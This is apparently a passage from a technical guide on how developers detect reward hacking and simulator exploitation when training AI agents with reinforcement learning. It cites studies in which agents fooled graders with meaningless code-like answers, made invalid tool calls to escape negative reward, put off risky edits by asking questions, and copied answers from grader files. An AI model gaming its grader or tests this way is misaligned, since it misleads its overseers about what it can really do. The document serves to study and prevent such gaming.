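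Some tasks are impossible on the real tools, for example because a shop has stopped selling the product the user wants. Gaia2 deliberately includes similar tasks and requires the agent to report the problem. If the grader accepts only a completed order, every policy will fail. Too little time or memory can also make a sound attempt fail. Terminal-Bench 4.0, an update to a benchmark of command-line tasks, adjusted these limits and repaired faulty tasks, and agents then had fewer timeouts and errors. Developers can find many such problems by running a known solution on the real tools just before the test. They should also rerun the starting checkpoint then, because if they reuse an old result, a change in the service could look like an effect of training.

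A gap may also arise because the simulated and real success rates come from different tasks. Williams and colleagues separated this effect from simulator error when they predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and on older conversations from GPT-5.2's release. The difference between the two simulations showed the effect of using older conversations. The difference between the simulation on newer conversations and GPT-5.4's real behaviour showed the effect of the simulated environment. The two errors can partly cancel, so a small total error doesn't mean the simulator is accurate. Without the environment's contribution, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

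### Exploitation without a gap

A policy that fools the grader may appear to succeed with both simulated and real tools. Gaia2's apps are ordinary programs, and its grader compares each state-changing action with a reference solution. The grader uses code to check exact values, such as an email's ID, and a language model to judge free text. In search tasks, it checks only the agent's final message to the user.

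When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of this grader, the agent learned to fill its final message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. In one case, a user had asked which contact they shared the most calendar events with. The agent said it had found the answer, then wrote a long series of nested conditions that never named anyone, and the judging model accepted it.

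A replay with the same grader would not reveal this exploit, because the agent would send the same message and the grader would probably accept it again. Fresh runs would have the same weakness, and an audit for impossible tool outputs would find nothing, because the apps had returned correct data. The developer needs people, or a grader not used in training, to check a sample of the successes. Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by adding a check on the message's style.

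In a test on 450 attempts that people had labelled, 99% of those the grader accepted were real successes, compared with 53% of those accepted by a language model judging alone. But the attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, and a policy trained against the grader might exploit mistakes that those models rarely trigger.

A flaw in how developers collect training data can have a similar effect. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on sessions with real users. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The training didn't use a simulator, so there was no simulated success rate to compare with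 a real one.

Simulator exploitation can leave the average gap unchanged if the policy's real skills improve at the same time. Suppose 6% of the refund agent's attempts are false successes at the start of training because the simulator accepts badly formatted dates. By step 500 the agent formats dates correctly, but 6% of its attempts are now false successes because it sends order numbers without checking them. The replay gap is 6 points at both checkpoints, assuming no simulated failures succeed on replay. The developer can find the change by grouping the false successes by the first difference between the simulator and the real tool that affected the outcome.

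A bad habit may also be harmless on the test tasks. If 1% of customers misquote their order number, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of including no such customer. The developer should add such tasks and also count lookups on every task, including those that succeed.

Easy tests can also fail to reveal a model's habit of taking shortcuts. Thaman (2026, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve properly or by a shortcut, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. All 13 took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, even though the same shortcuts were available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none on the standard tasks but took them on 1.8% of the hard ones. That increase alone could be chance, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be.

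### Tests of cause

The most direct comparison is with the starting checkpoint, which differs from the later one only in the training between them. Comparing two related models is less reliable. Thaman found that DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models have the same architecture and initial training, and R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. But V3 also had later training, of a different kind, so Thaman does not attribute the difference to reinforcement learning alone.

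If the developer suspects a particular action, they can count how often the policy takes it at each checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues caught another of Composer's exploits this way. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code edits it made, and it could avoid a penalty by not editing, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. They noticed that Composer was making edits less often and changed the reward to stop the decline.

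For the refund agent, the developer should count the refund requests it sends without first looking up the order, then divide by the total number of refund requests, because a more capable agent will reach the refund step more often. A rising share shows that training has strengthened the habit, but the simulator's false confirmations may not be the reason, since a penalty for long transcripts would also discourage lookups.

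Changing the simulator can reveal a problem even when the developer has no particular flaw in mind. In the LOGIGEN experiment, replacing the model that played the customer revealed a fall in later checkpoints' scores. However, the second simulator may simply be harder. To allow for this, the developer can train one agent in each of two simulators and test both agents in both, as in this invented example:

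| | Tested in simulator A | Tested in simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained in simulator A | 80% | 60% |
| Agent trained in simulator B | 65% | 75% |

Each agent leads by 15 points in the simulator it trained in. If one agent were better overall, it would lead in both simulators, and if one simulator were easier, both agents would do better there. The agents have therefore learned something specific to their own simulators, although it could be harmless familiarity with the output format.

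Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to write plans that earn a high score under rules such as tax or airline regulations. Gemini 3 Flash simulated each plan's consequences and scored them. To test whether the model had found loopholes in the rules or quirks in the simulator, they showed the model 441 pairs of plans, in both orders, and asked which plan in each pair the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time and tended to choose whichever plan came first. They take this as evidence that the plans did not merely exploit the simulator's preferences.

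That evidence is weak, because a policy can exploit an error it can't predict, as the refund agent did. Liu, Mou and colleagues also asked human reviewers to check how the simulator translated plans into actions, and 89.8% of their judgments were favourable. But the reviewers did not see the consequences or the final scores, where errors could also have raised the reward. Scoring the same plans with a second simulator would be a better test.

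Repairing a suspected flaw is usually more informative. Thaman tightened the test environment, for example by limiting which files the agent could read. The share of cases with shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, but task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had copied the answers from a hidden file, and when it could no longer access that file, it solved the task properly. Because a repair can stop an exploit without lowering the success rate, the developer should also count how often the suspicious action occurs. They may also need to repair several flaws. Thaman's most effective single change reduced shortcuts by 41.5%, compared with 87.7% for all the changes together.

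Cursor reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software bugs, after hiding the repositories' history and blocking most network access. Either source could reveal the answers. The changes lowered the score by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.5 points for Composer 2.5, and 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 Max. Opus 4.8 Max seems to have relied on those sources more than Opus 4.6 did. But blocking the network may also prevent legitimate research, so copied answers may not account for all 9.1 points.

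### Repairing the refund simulator

Suppose most of the false successes in the refund agent's 80% simulated score at step 500 involve order numbers that don't exist. The developer gives the simulator the shop's table of orders and adds a program that rejects any refund request whose order number is not in the table. The developer then reruns both checkpoints on the same tasks, without further training.

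| Checkpoint | Original simulator | Repaired simulator | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| Step 500 | 80% | 53% | 27 points |
| Change | +30 points | +7 points | +23 points |

The flaw added 4 points before training and 27 by step 500, so about 23 points come from behaviour that training strengthened. After the repair, 7 points of the original 30-point gain remain.

This conclusion assumes that the repair changed nothing else. If the new program also rejected valid numbers that customers had typed with a space, simulated success would fall for another reason. The developer can check for this by running the repaired simulator on recorded calls that the real payment system accepted.

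It also assumes that the difference is too large to be due to chance. If the developer measured each of the four success rates with 400 separate attempts, the 23-point estimate would have a standard error of about 4.8 points. Using the same tasks for all four should reduce that error.

As with the replay gap, the higher success rate explains part of the increase. If 8% of simulated successes had depended on the flaw at both checkpoints, the fall would still have grown from 4 points to 6.4. That accounts for 2.4 points of the 23-point increase and leaves about 21 unexplained.

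The estimate may also be too low. When the repaired tool rejects a request, the agent may look up the order and finish the task properly. Such an attempt succeeds in both simulators, so it adds nothing to the 23 points even though the agent tried the exploit. Such recovery may also explain why the agent at step 500 succeeds 53% of the time in the repaired simulator but 48% on replay. Other simulator errors could produce the same difference, and fresh runs on the real tools would help show which explanation is right.

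The repair shows how much the later checkpoint depends on the flaw. To find out whether reward from the flaw taught the agent to stop looking up orders, the developer has to retrain from the starting checkpoint in the repaired simulator. If the new agents keep looking up orders, the false confirmations probably caused the original agent to stop. If they also stop, something else is the cause, perhaps a penalty for long transcripts. This comparison needs several runs in each simulator. The developer should then measure the replay gap again, because the new agents may have exploited a different flaw.

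### Combining the results

An audit can help explain why replays and fresh runs disagree, as they did in the ALFWorld test. The table lists several combinations of results, with the most likely explanation and the next test to run for each. "Grows" and "steady" describe the change from the starting checkpoint to a later one on the same tasks.

| Replay gap | Fresh-run gap | Audit | Likeliest explanation | Next test |
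|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | Grows | More impossible outputs in rewarded attempts | The policy exploits the simulator and can't recover on the real tools | Repair the flaw and rerun both checkpoints, then retrain |
| Grows | Steady | More impossible outputs in rewarded attempts | The policy exploits the simulator but recovers when a real tool rejects its call | Let the policy continue after the rejection, and count extra calls and irreversible mistakes |
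| Grows | Steady | No change | Later calls use generated values, such as booking numbers, that differ on replay | Substitute the real values, and replay some real trajectories |
| Steady | Grows | No change | The policy handles the live service's failures badly | Resend the failed calls, and add the same failures to the simulator |
| Large but steady | Large but steady | Impossible outputs, equally common at both checkpoints | The simulator has errors that training has not strengthened | Sort the false successes by cause, in case one has replaced another |
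| Large but steady | Large but steady | No impossible outputs | Some tasks are impossible or the real service has changed | Run a known solution on the real tools |
| Near zero | Near zero | Correct tool outputs, but people reject some successes | The policy fools the grader | Regrade a sample with people or a grader not used in training |
| Near zero | Near zero | No impossible outputs, but a risky action is more common | The habit is harmless on these tasks | Add tasks on which the action should fail |
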